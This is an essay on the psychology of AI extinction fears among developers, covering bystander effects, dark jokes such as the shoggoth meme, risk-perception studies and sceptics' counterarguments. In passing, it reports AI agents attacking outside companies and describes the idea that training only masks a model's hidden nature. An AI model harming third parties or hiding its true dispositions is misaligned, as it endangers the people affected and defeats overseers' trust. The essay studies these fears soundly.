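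People learn from what their colleagues do as well as what they say, so a group can still influence its members when it discusses its fears openly. A new engineer may hear over lunch that the company could end the world, then see everyone return to their desks, which makes staying look normal. Researchers have not tested this at AI companies. It would explain how someone can be surrounded by people who admit their fear and still find it easy to carry on, which pluralistic ignorance can't explain.

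Darley and Latané's seizure experiment is also a closer match than the smoke experiment, because the students knew that others could hear the emergency and still tended to leave it to them. If each of five listeners has a 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, almost the same as for a single listener. The person having the seizure is hardly worse off, because one helper is enough. One person is also enough to warn the public about AI, as Coxon did in September. But slowing AI down takes many people acting together, so each employee who leaves it to the others makes a slowdown less likely.

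## Nervous laughter and dark jokes about AI catastrophe

AI developers who talk openly about extinction sometimes joke about it, and outsiders have laughed at the idea too. People laugh for many reasons, so laughter doesn't necessarily mean they are avoiding the thought of the danger, though critics can easily read it that way. Some of those who joke about the end of the world have also argued seriously that AI could cause it.

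### Altman's joke about great companies

In 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In an interview on stage at an Airbnb conference, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". In *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, Weinberger (2015) listed this among Altman's best remarks of the day.

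Altman took the danger seriously. Earlier that year, in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he had called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Weinberger reports that in the same interview Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were President Obama. He had also just invested in a company doing safety research.

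Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, describes the remark as "at least partially in jest". The joke is probably in the second half, because great companies wouldn't matter if the world were about to end. Altman was making fun of people who see a catastrophe coming and go into business anyway, and a few months later he co-founded OpenAI.

Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* notes that people now usually share Altman's remark without the part about companies, which turns it into a plain prediction of doom. The article interprets the full remark as acknowledging that powerful technologies bring both benefits and responsibilities. That interpretation is generous, since Altman did say "probably", but a single line from a stage interview is poor evidence of anyone's considered estimate.

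### Laughter in the White House briefing room

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He then quoted an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

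In the official transcript, hosted by the American Presidency Project, the room laughs after this question. Jean-Pierre laughed too and said that Doocy's delivery was "quite something". He asked whether the warning was as crazy as it sounded, and she answered that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place". The room laughed again when he repeated the line about everyone dying, and she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

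Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* puts the first laugh right after the quotation, before Doocy's question. In that version people laughed at the warning itself, whereas in the official transcript they may have been laughing at Doocy's understatement. The official transcript is probably more reliable, since Mediaite gives the wrong day for the briefing.

Nobody laughed earlier in the briefing when reporters asked about a shooting at a school in Nashville. Those deaths were real and recent, while extinction by AI may have sounded like science fiction to the people in the room. But Doocy also asked his question in a deadpan voice, and nobody had asked about Nashville that way, so the difference in reaction may owe as much to his delivery as to what people believed.

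### "What's your p(doom)?" and the shoggoth

On the Israeli technology site CTech, Nicole Levin, who works at an AI start-up in Silicon Valley, described a party at a house shared by ten people, most of whom worked in AI. She had often heard people at such gatherings ask about p(doom) as casually as they might mention the weather. She says the term began as a joke on internet forums.

This small talk depends on a convention that outsiders don't share. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. When millions of people came across such numbers in September 2026, they took them as a safety warning.

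AI developers' best-known joke about their work is a drawing of two shoggoths, shapeless monsters with many eyes and tentacles from a 1936 story by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, traces it to a Twitter post by @TetraspaceWest on 30 December 2022. One shoggoth represents GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. The other represents the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The second shoggoth looks almost identical to the first but wears a small smiley-face mask.

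The joke's serious point about alignment is that this training gives a model a friendly surface and leaves the rest as strange as before. The artist told The New York Times that the comparison didn't necessarily mean AI was evil, only that its true nature might be unknowable. Goujon and Ricci point out in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* that in Lovecraft's darker original story, the shoggoths were the slaves of an ancient civilisation, which collapsed because it had created them.

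The drawing soon spread through the industry. An AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop called it "the most important meme in A.I.", according to a New York Times article reprinted in part in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023). In a passage quoted by Newsio, Kevin Roose, who wrote the article, thought it historically unusual for insiders to call their own creations horrors "even as a joke". Guests at an AI party in December 2025 could still pick up shoggoth stickers, according to the RLHF Book, a textbook on this kind of training.

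An engineer who puts that sticker on a laptop is hardly avoiding the thought that AI might be dangerous, but familiarity could make the thought less frightening. It's difficult to stay afraid of something cuddly that sits on your desk. Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts and 630 images that linked shoggoths with AI, and the images included soft toys and figurines.

### Milgram's nervous participants

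Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, saw people laugh while doing something they thought was terrible. In his best-known experiment, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The stranger was working with Milgram and received no shocks. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then went silent. Milgram (1963) reports that 14 of the men eventually refused to continue, while 26 went all the way to 450 volts.

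Fourteen men laughed or smiled nervously, and three of them had uncontrollable fits of laughter. One, a 46-year-old encyclopedia salesman, convulsed so violently that the researchers had to stop the session. Milgram found the laughter "entirely out of place, even bizarre". He interpreted it as a sign of tension, like the sweating, trembling and stuttering he also saw. Afterwards, the men took pains to explain that they hadn't enjoyed hurting anyone.

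Milgram did not say how many of the 14 men who laughed went on to the highest shock. If laughing had nothing to do with obeying, we would expect about nine of them to have done so, since 26 of all 40 men did (14 × 26/40 = 9.1). So the experiment shows that people can laugh under great strain, but we can't tell from it whether laughing helps them carry on.

In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram describes a participant he calls Morris Braverman, a 39-year-old social worker who laughed harder as the shocks grew stronger and rubbed his face to hide it. When an interviewer later asked how painful the last shocks had been, Braverman marked a point past "extremely painful", the end of the scale. He called his laughter "a sheer reaction to a totally impossible situation" and said he had felt "totally helpless".

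Braverman didn't play down the pain, as he would have if he had been denying what he was doing. He was obviously distressed and knew that he was hurting someone, yet felt unable to stop, much like the lab employees who see a danger and think they can't change anything. But he could have stopped. In the same series of experiments, Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, politely refused to go on at 210 volts. She seemed calm, and said afterwards that she had not felt tense at all.

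Another possible reason for the laughter is that some participants suspected a trick. Milgram wrote in 1963 that nearly all the men believed the shocks were real, but in his later survey of people from the whole series of experiments, only 56 percent said they had fully believed it.

### Why people laugh at frightening things

The oldest explanation for nervous laughter is that it releases tension. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that nervous energy builds up in the body and escapes through laughter, and Sigmund Freud later developed a similar theory. Nobody has found such a store of energy, though the theory seems to fit what happened in Milgram's laboratory. If Braverman's laughter did release tension, it didn't release enough, because he became less able to control his laughter with each shock.

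The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010 that people are amused when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time, which they call a benign violation. In one of their experiments, people read about a church that raffled off an SUV to attract new members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers both tended to think this was wrong, but non-churchgoers were more likely to find it funny, presumably because they cared less about the dignity of churches.

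Distance can also make a violation seem harmless. McGraw and his colleagues later asked people to rate jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012. People found the jokes funnier in the weeks after the storm, when it no longer felt threatening, and then less funny as they stopped caring about it. Extinction by AI would be an extremely serious violation, but people may be able to laugh at it as long as it remains hypothetical.

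If McGraw and Warren are right, jokes about AI catastrophe should become less funny as the danger starts to feel close. Altman spoke far more gravely in September 2026 than he had in 2015, which fits their prediction. But by then he also led a company with worried employees and investors, and a joke about the end of the world would have been bad for business. Their theory also does not easily explain Braverman's case, because he saw nothing harmless in what he was doing.

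Other psychologists see humour as a way to regulate emotion. In experiments published in 2012, Andrea Samson and James Gross showed people unpleasant photographs and asked them either to respond with humour or simply to look. Making jokes reduced people's negative feelings, and good-natured jokes worked better than mocking ones. To make the jokes, people had to look at the picture and find another way of seeing it.

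Humour can also work by distraction. Madelijn Strick and her colleagues showed people upsetting pictures, followed by something funny or something pleasant but not funny. The funny material improved their mood more, because understanding a joke takes up attention that would otherwise go to the upsetting picture. An AI developer who finds a new way of looking at the danger is still thinking about it, but one who uses jokes to think about something else is practising a mild form of defensive avoidance.

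Laughter also affects the people who hear it. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran suggested in 1998 that it evolved as a signal that an apparent threat was a false alarm and the group could relax. Theories about the origins of laughter are hard to test, but there is good evidence that laughter is mainly social. The psychologist Robert Provine listened to 1,200 episodes of laughter in everyday conversation and found that no more than a fifth followed anything resembling a joke. In another study, people laughed about 30 times as often in company as they did alone.

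A newcomer who mentions extinction and hears colleagues laugh may therefore conclude that there is nothing to worry about, like the students who saw others ignore the smoke. But joking can also help worried people find each other. Someone who asks about p(doom) at a party can learn how frightened the others are without admitting fear, and can treat the question as a joke if nobody else is worried.

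### Gallows humour in dangerous work

People in distressing jobs often say that dark jokes help them cope. *Sanity through Insanity*, a study of American veterans, quotes a description of gallows humour as "a way to maintain sanity under insane circumstances". It reviews research on doctors, police officers and firefighters and gives two reasons why such jokes might help. They can make a hopeless situation seem more manageable and bring a group together, because members share a private code that outsiders would find shocking.

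The evidence is thin, though. Mercer, Morgan and Lotto (2024) interviewed ten experienced paramedics for *A qualitative exploration of the views of paramedics*, and building resilience was one of the main themes. But they recruited by word of mouth and had no comparison group. Paramedics who coped badly, whether or not they joked, may already have left the job.

For *How does the use of humour in the UK ambulance service*, Lancaster and Phillips (2021) searched nine databases for British research on humour and paramedics' well-being and found only four studies that met their criteria. Two of the four were designed to study something else. Dark humour plausibly helps ambulance crews, but the evidence is mostly crews' own reports.

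*Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* distinguishes dark jokes by people who are suffering, such as cancer patients, from jokes by people whom the subject doesn't directly affect. AI developers fit neither group, because they could die in the catastrophe they joke about and may also help cause it.

A joke could comfort a paramedic and an AI engineer equally well, but only the paramedic's recovery clearly benefits anyone else, since the engineer may go back to training a more dangerous model. Nuclear strategists are a closer parallel to AI engineers than paramedics are, and Cohn found that the strategists' clever vocabulary made her less afraid of nuclear war.

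### Funny and frightening messages about climate change

Jokes might make an audience take a danger less seriously, or they might reach people who would ignore a grim warning. Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, tested this by randomly assigning young adults to watch a frightening, funny or purely informative video about climate change, or an unrelated video for comparison. Both the frightening and the funny video made people more willing to take part in activism, and the frightening one also made them see climate change as riskier.

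Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment under a plan fixed in advance, using the same videos, questions and design with a similar group of people. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues failed to reproduce the main effects of either fear or humour, as FORRT records. They did again find that the effect of the funny video depended on age. It raised perceived risk only among those aged 18 to about 22.

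This evidence gives little reason to expect much from a funny video about AI, but there is also little sign that humour makes people complacent. In wider research on persuasion, Nathan Walter and his colleagues pooled 89 studies in 2018 and found that humour made messages slightly more persuasive on average. In 2007, Robin Nabi and her colleagues found that people like someone who makes a funny argument and argue back less, but also tend to dismiss the message as just a joke.

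That could help explain why Altman's remark caused so little alarm in 2015. People could enjoy it and assume he didn't mean it. But most people had never used anything like ChatGPT then, so they might have ignored the same warning even if he had given it seriously.

### What a laugh can reveal

People may laugh about extinction out of disbelief, fear, embarrassment or solidarity. A laugh can also be a form of denial, but only if the person finds the danger frightening and uses the joke to get away from it. Jean-Pierre's laugh in the briefing room is weak evidence of denial, because she gave her stock answer about a "comprehensive process" both before anyone laughed and afterwards. She would probably have avoided the question even if it hadn't frightened her, as press secretaries often do.

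A joke may affect AI developers mainly by letting them honestly admit their fear without having to act on it. If an engineer tells colleagues in earnest that their work could kill everyone, somebody may ask what the engineer plans to do about it, but if the engineer says it as a joke, people laugh and the conversation moves on. This may be why such jokes are comfortable to tell, though Hubinger and Marks stayed without joking about it.

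## The case that the dread is the mistake

Sceptics think the explanations so far are wrong to treat the calm of AI developers as a puzzle. If advanced AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, an engineer who trains models and sleeps well is behaving like any other engineer, and psychologists should instead ask why some of that engineer's colleagues are terrified.

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so it is reasonable to start from the view that the dread of AI is a mistake. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after sixty years there is still no evidence of the "intelligence explosion" that recursive self-improvement is supposed to cause. It treats the loss of control over a superintelligence as speculation and ranks it below harms that people can already observe, such as lost jobs and concentrated power.

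The events of 2026 have weakened that argument. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents have attacked outside companies, so it's harder to say that nothing has happened. But neither development is an intelligence explosion or a takeover, and a sceptic can still say that the decisive steps exist only in forecasts.

### What people gain by warning of doom

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, tried to explain the alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter he wrote in The Batch for Halloween 2024. He thinks scenarios of AI taking over owe more to science fiction than to science, and he lists what people can gain by describing them. Companies that train large models can persuade governments to burden their competitors, including those that release models for anyone to download. Entrepreneurs can impress investors, who may infer that a technology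 capable of destroying the world is worth a lot. Politicians can pose as saviours, some businesses can sell help complying with new rules, and almost anyone can get attention.

Ng also describes a process that requires no deliberate strategy. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receives praise and says something stronger the next time. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. A sincere person could end up much more frightened than the evidence alone would have made them.

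If praise drives this escalation, people who get no praise should not have become more alarmed. Until 2023 that was roughly true. Public warnings intensified after ChatGPT appeared, but respondents to AI Impacts' surveys gave a lower average probability of extremely bad outcomes in 2023 than in 2022. Later evidence counts against Ng. The employees who voiced their distrust of unreleased models in November 2026 did so anonymously, and many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* without giving their names, so neither group could expect public praise.

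The evidence is also mixed for the claim that companies use fear to get favourable regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, which fits the claim well. But in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB-1047, a California safety bill that Ng also disliked. A company that wanted strict rules for everyone should have welcomed the bill, unless it hoped to shape more lenient federal laws.

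An essay in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One of its answers is that executives give up far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products already do. This criticism was fair while the warnings came without commitments. It became less convincing in September 2026, when Altman and Dario Amodei proposed to slow down, although neither has given up much yet.

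The same suspicion exists on the political left. Marx (2026), a technology critic writing in The Nation, argues that Senator Bernie Sanders is responding to "deceptive narratives floated by the industry". But Sanders was the first member of Congress to demand a halt to new AI data centres, so the industry would have been foolish to frighten him on purpose.

Another suggestion is that people who fear for humanity are really afraid for their own status. Programmers and researchers have earned high pay and respect for being clever, and AI can now do much of what made them valuable. Hieu Pham's question about what would be left for humans to do fits this idea. The timing fits less well, because AI Impacts' respondents already took the danger seriously in 2016, when AI threatened hardly any researcher's job. Samuel Marks says the most senior people at the labs worry most, and they have gained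 the most status from AI. Fear of becoming useless may add to some people's dread, but probably didn't cause it.

### Motives, sincerity and truth

Ng qualifies his argument, writing that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather judge policies by their effects. He also declares his loyalties to the AI community and open-source software.

A motive for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning helps the company, then the warning isn't evidence either way. We should look at the other evidence rather than conclude that AI is safe. The same applies to reassurance. Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he would have reason to call the danger nonsense even if it were real.

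Warnings are more credible when people lose something by giving them. Coxon gave up shares, Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Korbak and his two colleagues believe they lost their jobs for putting safety first, although OpenAI denies it. But speaking out also has rewards, since Coxon's post made him famous within days.

Sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Charles Laughead gave up almost everything for Dorothy Martin's prophecy of a flood that never came. Hinton and Coxon know far more about AI than Laughead knew about floods, and that knowledge should persuade us much more than what they gave up.

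### Nuclear power and dread risk

Sceptics can find better support in research on how people judge danger. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it kills many people at once. The ratings fell into two groups, which the researchers called dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, its effects are delayed or invisible, and scientists understand it poorly.

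Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how several groups ranked 30 items by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while professional risk assessors placed it 20th. The professionals thought swimming, surgery and X-rays were riskier than the other groups did.

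The researchers found that much of this disagreement arose because experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while laypeople also considered how bad a disaster could be. Almost 40 percent of laypeople expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

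So far the public's figures look much too high. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion killed about 30 people within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of those most exposed. But the experts were also overconfident. In 1979 the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary after reviewers found that it understated the uncertainty.

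Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same pattern when they repeated the 1978 study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), with 83 Americans, eight of whom they excluded. On a scale where the least risky item scored 10, nuclear power averaged 64, behind only handguns at 77 and ahead of motor vehicles at 50, although cars kill far more people. The two dimensions still explained the ratings, and dread mattered more than it had in 1978. The sample was small, but it's unusual for a finding in this field to replicate so well after nearly 40 years.

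Extinction by AI would score near the extreme on both dimensions. Nobody outside the labs chose the risk, few people think they could control it, everyone would die, and no scientist has ever observed such an event. So a sceptic can argue that people would find AI terrifying whether or not it was dangerous. The public shows signs of treating the AI industry as it treats nuclear power. Fortune cites polls in which at least 71 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. But many of them may just dislike the noise or fear higher electricity bills.

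Mistaken dread can kill people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks because they drove to avoid flying. New Humanist raises a similar worry that powerful people's fear of AI could make the world less safe and stable. The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in a manifesto that Salon (2024) quotes, calling deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder".

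Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison, because its experts were calm while the public was frightened, and many of the people most frightened by AI are the ones who build it. The expert ratings in *Rating the Risks* were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, so dread did not seem to influence them. If AI researchers judge risk in the same way, dread can't explain their fear.

But they may not be able to judge it that way. The professionals in the 1970s could look up how many people most hazards killed each year. The figure for human extinction is zero, and it would stay at zero until the year everyone died. AI researchers therefore have to rely on arguments and on tests of current models, which leave more room for feeling to influence their judgment than accident statistics do.

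Laypeople's ratings also weren't simply errors. *High impact low probability events* points out that they account for controllability and threats to future generations, which a count of annual deaths leaves out. People can also fear a risk too little. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, notes that most radiation experts consider X-rays and natural radon gas riskier than the public does. Radon causes little dread because it seeps into houses without anyone building it or profiting from it, but the US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year to it.

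### How feelings affect estimates of risk

Dread is one example of a wider tendency. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues proposed that people often judge a technology by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. On this account, people who like a technology consider it useful and safe, and people who dislike it consider it useless and dangerous, even though a useful technology can be very dangerous.

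In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated both again. Those who read that the risks were high lowered their opinion of the benefits, even though the text gave no information about benefits. Those who read that the benefits were large rated the risks lower, but those who read that the benefits were small did not rate the risks any higher.

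As Efendic and colleagues stress, this doesn't prove that feelings caused the change. Readers may have reasoned that an author who mentions only dangers has nothing good to report. But if the affect heuristic is at work, it should influence optimists too, leading an engineer excited about curing cancer to underestimate the danger just as it leads a frightened reader to underestimate the cures. Amodei fits neither pattern, because he expects both enormous medical benefits and a considerable risk of catastrophe.

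Vivid stories may also distort people's judgement. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Films provide many examples of machines that kill people. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to discuss, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

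George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and two colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people's fear of a danger can differ from their own estimate of the risk, and that the fear often determines what they do. Fear depends heavily on how vividly people imagine an outcome and very little on how probable it is.

In a study published the same year, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance, so people took the probability into account. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The thought of the shock was frightening at any probability, and making it 99 times as likely added only $3.

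If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, someone who gives it a 1 percent chance might be almost as frightened as someone who gives it 50 percent. We could then infer little from a person's terror about the size of the risk, or even about that person's own estimate of it. Meindertsma, for example, became frightened only when he pictured the catastrophe happening in his own life. GPT-4 had just given him new evidence, but that alone can hardly explain so large a change. A sceptic would say that imagining the catastrophe frightened him more than the evidence justified. But his earlier calm is no better a guide to the danger, because he hadn't yet imagined it.

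### Why people may fear extinction too little

The research on availability can equally explain why people neglect human extinction, since it has never happened and no one can remember an example. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the argument that people who judge risk by memorable examples will overlook new dangers and very large disasters. Whether AI is too vivid or not vivid enough depends on whether films count as examples, which the theory doesn't settle.

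Scope neglect, the spending counterpart of Slovic's psychic numbing, means that people will pay hardly any more to prevent a much larger loss. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Schubert and colleagues tested whether people recognise what would be special about extinction. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or between 80 and 100 percent dying. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will choose the first, because it involves four times as many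 deaths, while someone who thinks about all the generations who would never live may choose the second.

The researchers tried several versions of the question. The table shows the share of people who thought the second difference was greater, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected:

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or 100 percent of people die | 23% | 19% |
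| 80 or 100 percent of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80 or 100 percent of people become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but humanity has a wonderful future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% |

A short reminder of the lost future roughly doubled the share in both countries, so it seems that many people had overlooked that future. Of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent chose the second difference without a reminder.

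A sceptic can answthat ignoring people who will never exist is a moral opinion that nobody has shown to be a mistake. The experiments also cover only how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. They may help explain why governments spend little on preventing it, but they explain less about why an engineer stays calm. The engineer would die in the catastrophe, along with any children, and so has a reason for fear even without caring about distant generations.

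In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American gave humanity a 5 percent chance of going extinct this century from any cause, and the median Chinese participant gave 15 percent. The median American said the chance would have to be 30 percent for extinction to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent.

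These thresholds are very hard to defend by counting expected deaths. Suppose a 10 percent chance of losing a city of one million people would justify making it the top priority. That is 100,000 expected deaths, the same as a 1 in 80,000 chance of losing all eight billion people. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants about such a city first, to make the difference in scale obvious. Their median threshold for extinction fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but they were no more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare, education or homelessness. A 10 to 15 minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change priorities either.

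People's answers also depended on how researchers asked. In one survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. In another, participants ranked it sixth out of eight issues on average, just below law and order.

Both sides can use these results. Someone who fears AI will see people who accept a 5 percent chance of extinction and fail to respond, as scope neglect predicts. A sceptic will say they never meant the number. The sceptic's reading deserves some weight, since the AI researchers' median answer of 5 percent raised the same doubt. But if people say 5 percent because they have no idea, their calm isn't a considered judgement that the danger is tiny either.

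### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics of the alarm care less about whether it is correct than about the problems it draws attention away from. Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, reports that this complaint came up at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in San Diego in December 2025. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic noted that Yoshua Bengio had warned that powerful people might one day use AI to sway public opinion, but had not mentioned the fake videos already doing so. In a keynote speech, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether researchers were having "the wrong nightmares". When someone objected that everybody knew about problems like chatbot addiction, she replied, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

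The journal *Nature* had made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* notes that by then the question of extinction had reached the White House and Downing Street.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two claims in the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The first is that such talk causes something else, such as more hype and investment, and the second is that this draws attention away from present harms. The first claim is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. The paper accepts that people could cause some distraction by talking only about future systems and playing down the harm that current ones do.

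Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on ordinary readers in the United States and Britain. In three experiments in 2024, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. All the participants then rated what AI might do.

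The table compares people who read about threats to humanity with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
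| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the second experiment, and it did not fall again in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the frightening headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

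This is good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once, but much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader loses nothing by worrying about both dangers, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide what they will inspect. Nobody has measured whether fear of extinction takes staff away from other problems or persuades governments to hire more.

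The two kinds of harm have also become harder to separate. The attacks by OpenAI's agents harmed real companies and gave Amodei his main example of how a catastrophe might begin.

### What psychology can say about the size of the risk

If dread, vivid stories or a wish for attention distort people's views of AI, they will do so whether the true chance of extinction is 0.1 percent or 20 percent. So we can't learn which figure is closer by finding these biases in people who warn about AI. Finding them is a reason to trust anyone's estimate less, including those of people who feel calm.

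The experts' disagreement also seems to concern AI itself more than their emotions or values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, which included 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in what they expected to happen and what they thought would cause it, and rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of p(doom) are about as far apart as possible, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from failures.

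Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people give in public, which may differ from the reasons they came to believe something. Still, engineers can investigate the questions that divide LeCun and Yampolskiy. Even a perfect measure of both men's fear would not help answer those questions, but engineers can test whether alignment methods keep working as models become more capable and whether people can reliably stop an AI agent that misbehaves.

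The sceptics' explanation also covers fewer people than it seems to. It accounts for Huang, if he has studied the danger and found it negligible, and for the many engineers who agree with him. But it doesn't explain why Hubinger stays at Anthropic. Even if his estimate of the danger is far too high, he believes it, so the mistake would explain his fear but not his decision to keep working there.

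## Living with sustained dread: distress, coping and action

Dread of advanced AI can wear people down even if the sceptics are right and the danger is not real. Meindertsma's worst distress lasted about two months, but many people at frontier labs and safety organisations have lived with the thought of catastrophe for years, and each new model reminds them of it.

### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

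On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. According to *Are we making a monster?*, Lee's (2026) summary of the story for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, four people familiar with the matter blamed the difficulties on intense testing before each major release and on alarm at seeing the technology spread and improve faster than expected.

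These causes are hard to separate because a more capable model takes more work to test and is more frightening. But they need different remedies. The institute could hire more testers to reduce the workload, but it can't slow the technology down.

The institute's staff don't build frontier models, so guilt about building them is unlikely to explain the strain. Some of them needed help even though their work is protective, which ought to make the danger easier to live with.

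Testing AI can also be distressing in itself. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, discusses the mental health of red teamers, who look for harmful behaviour in a model by talking to it as a malicious user would. Someone who spends the day pretending to plan an attack may find it upsetting even if they don't fear extinction.

Lee writes that the burden is growing among AI developers too, and Coxon told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were "genuinely frightened", as The News International reported. But some well-known people have stepped back from AI companies for other reasons. IT Home's *Behind the AI race, workers' health becomes a new cost* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, stepped down in July because of long-term stress and poor health. She had been ill more often in seven months than at any other time in her life, and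 felt unable to keep up with the pace of a start-up. Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI gave up their full-time roles because of chronic illness. The article doesn't mention fear of AI in any of these cases, so the number of people who leave or take time off is a poor measure of dread.

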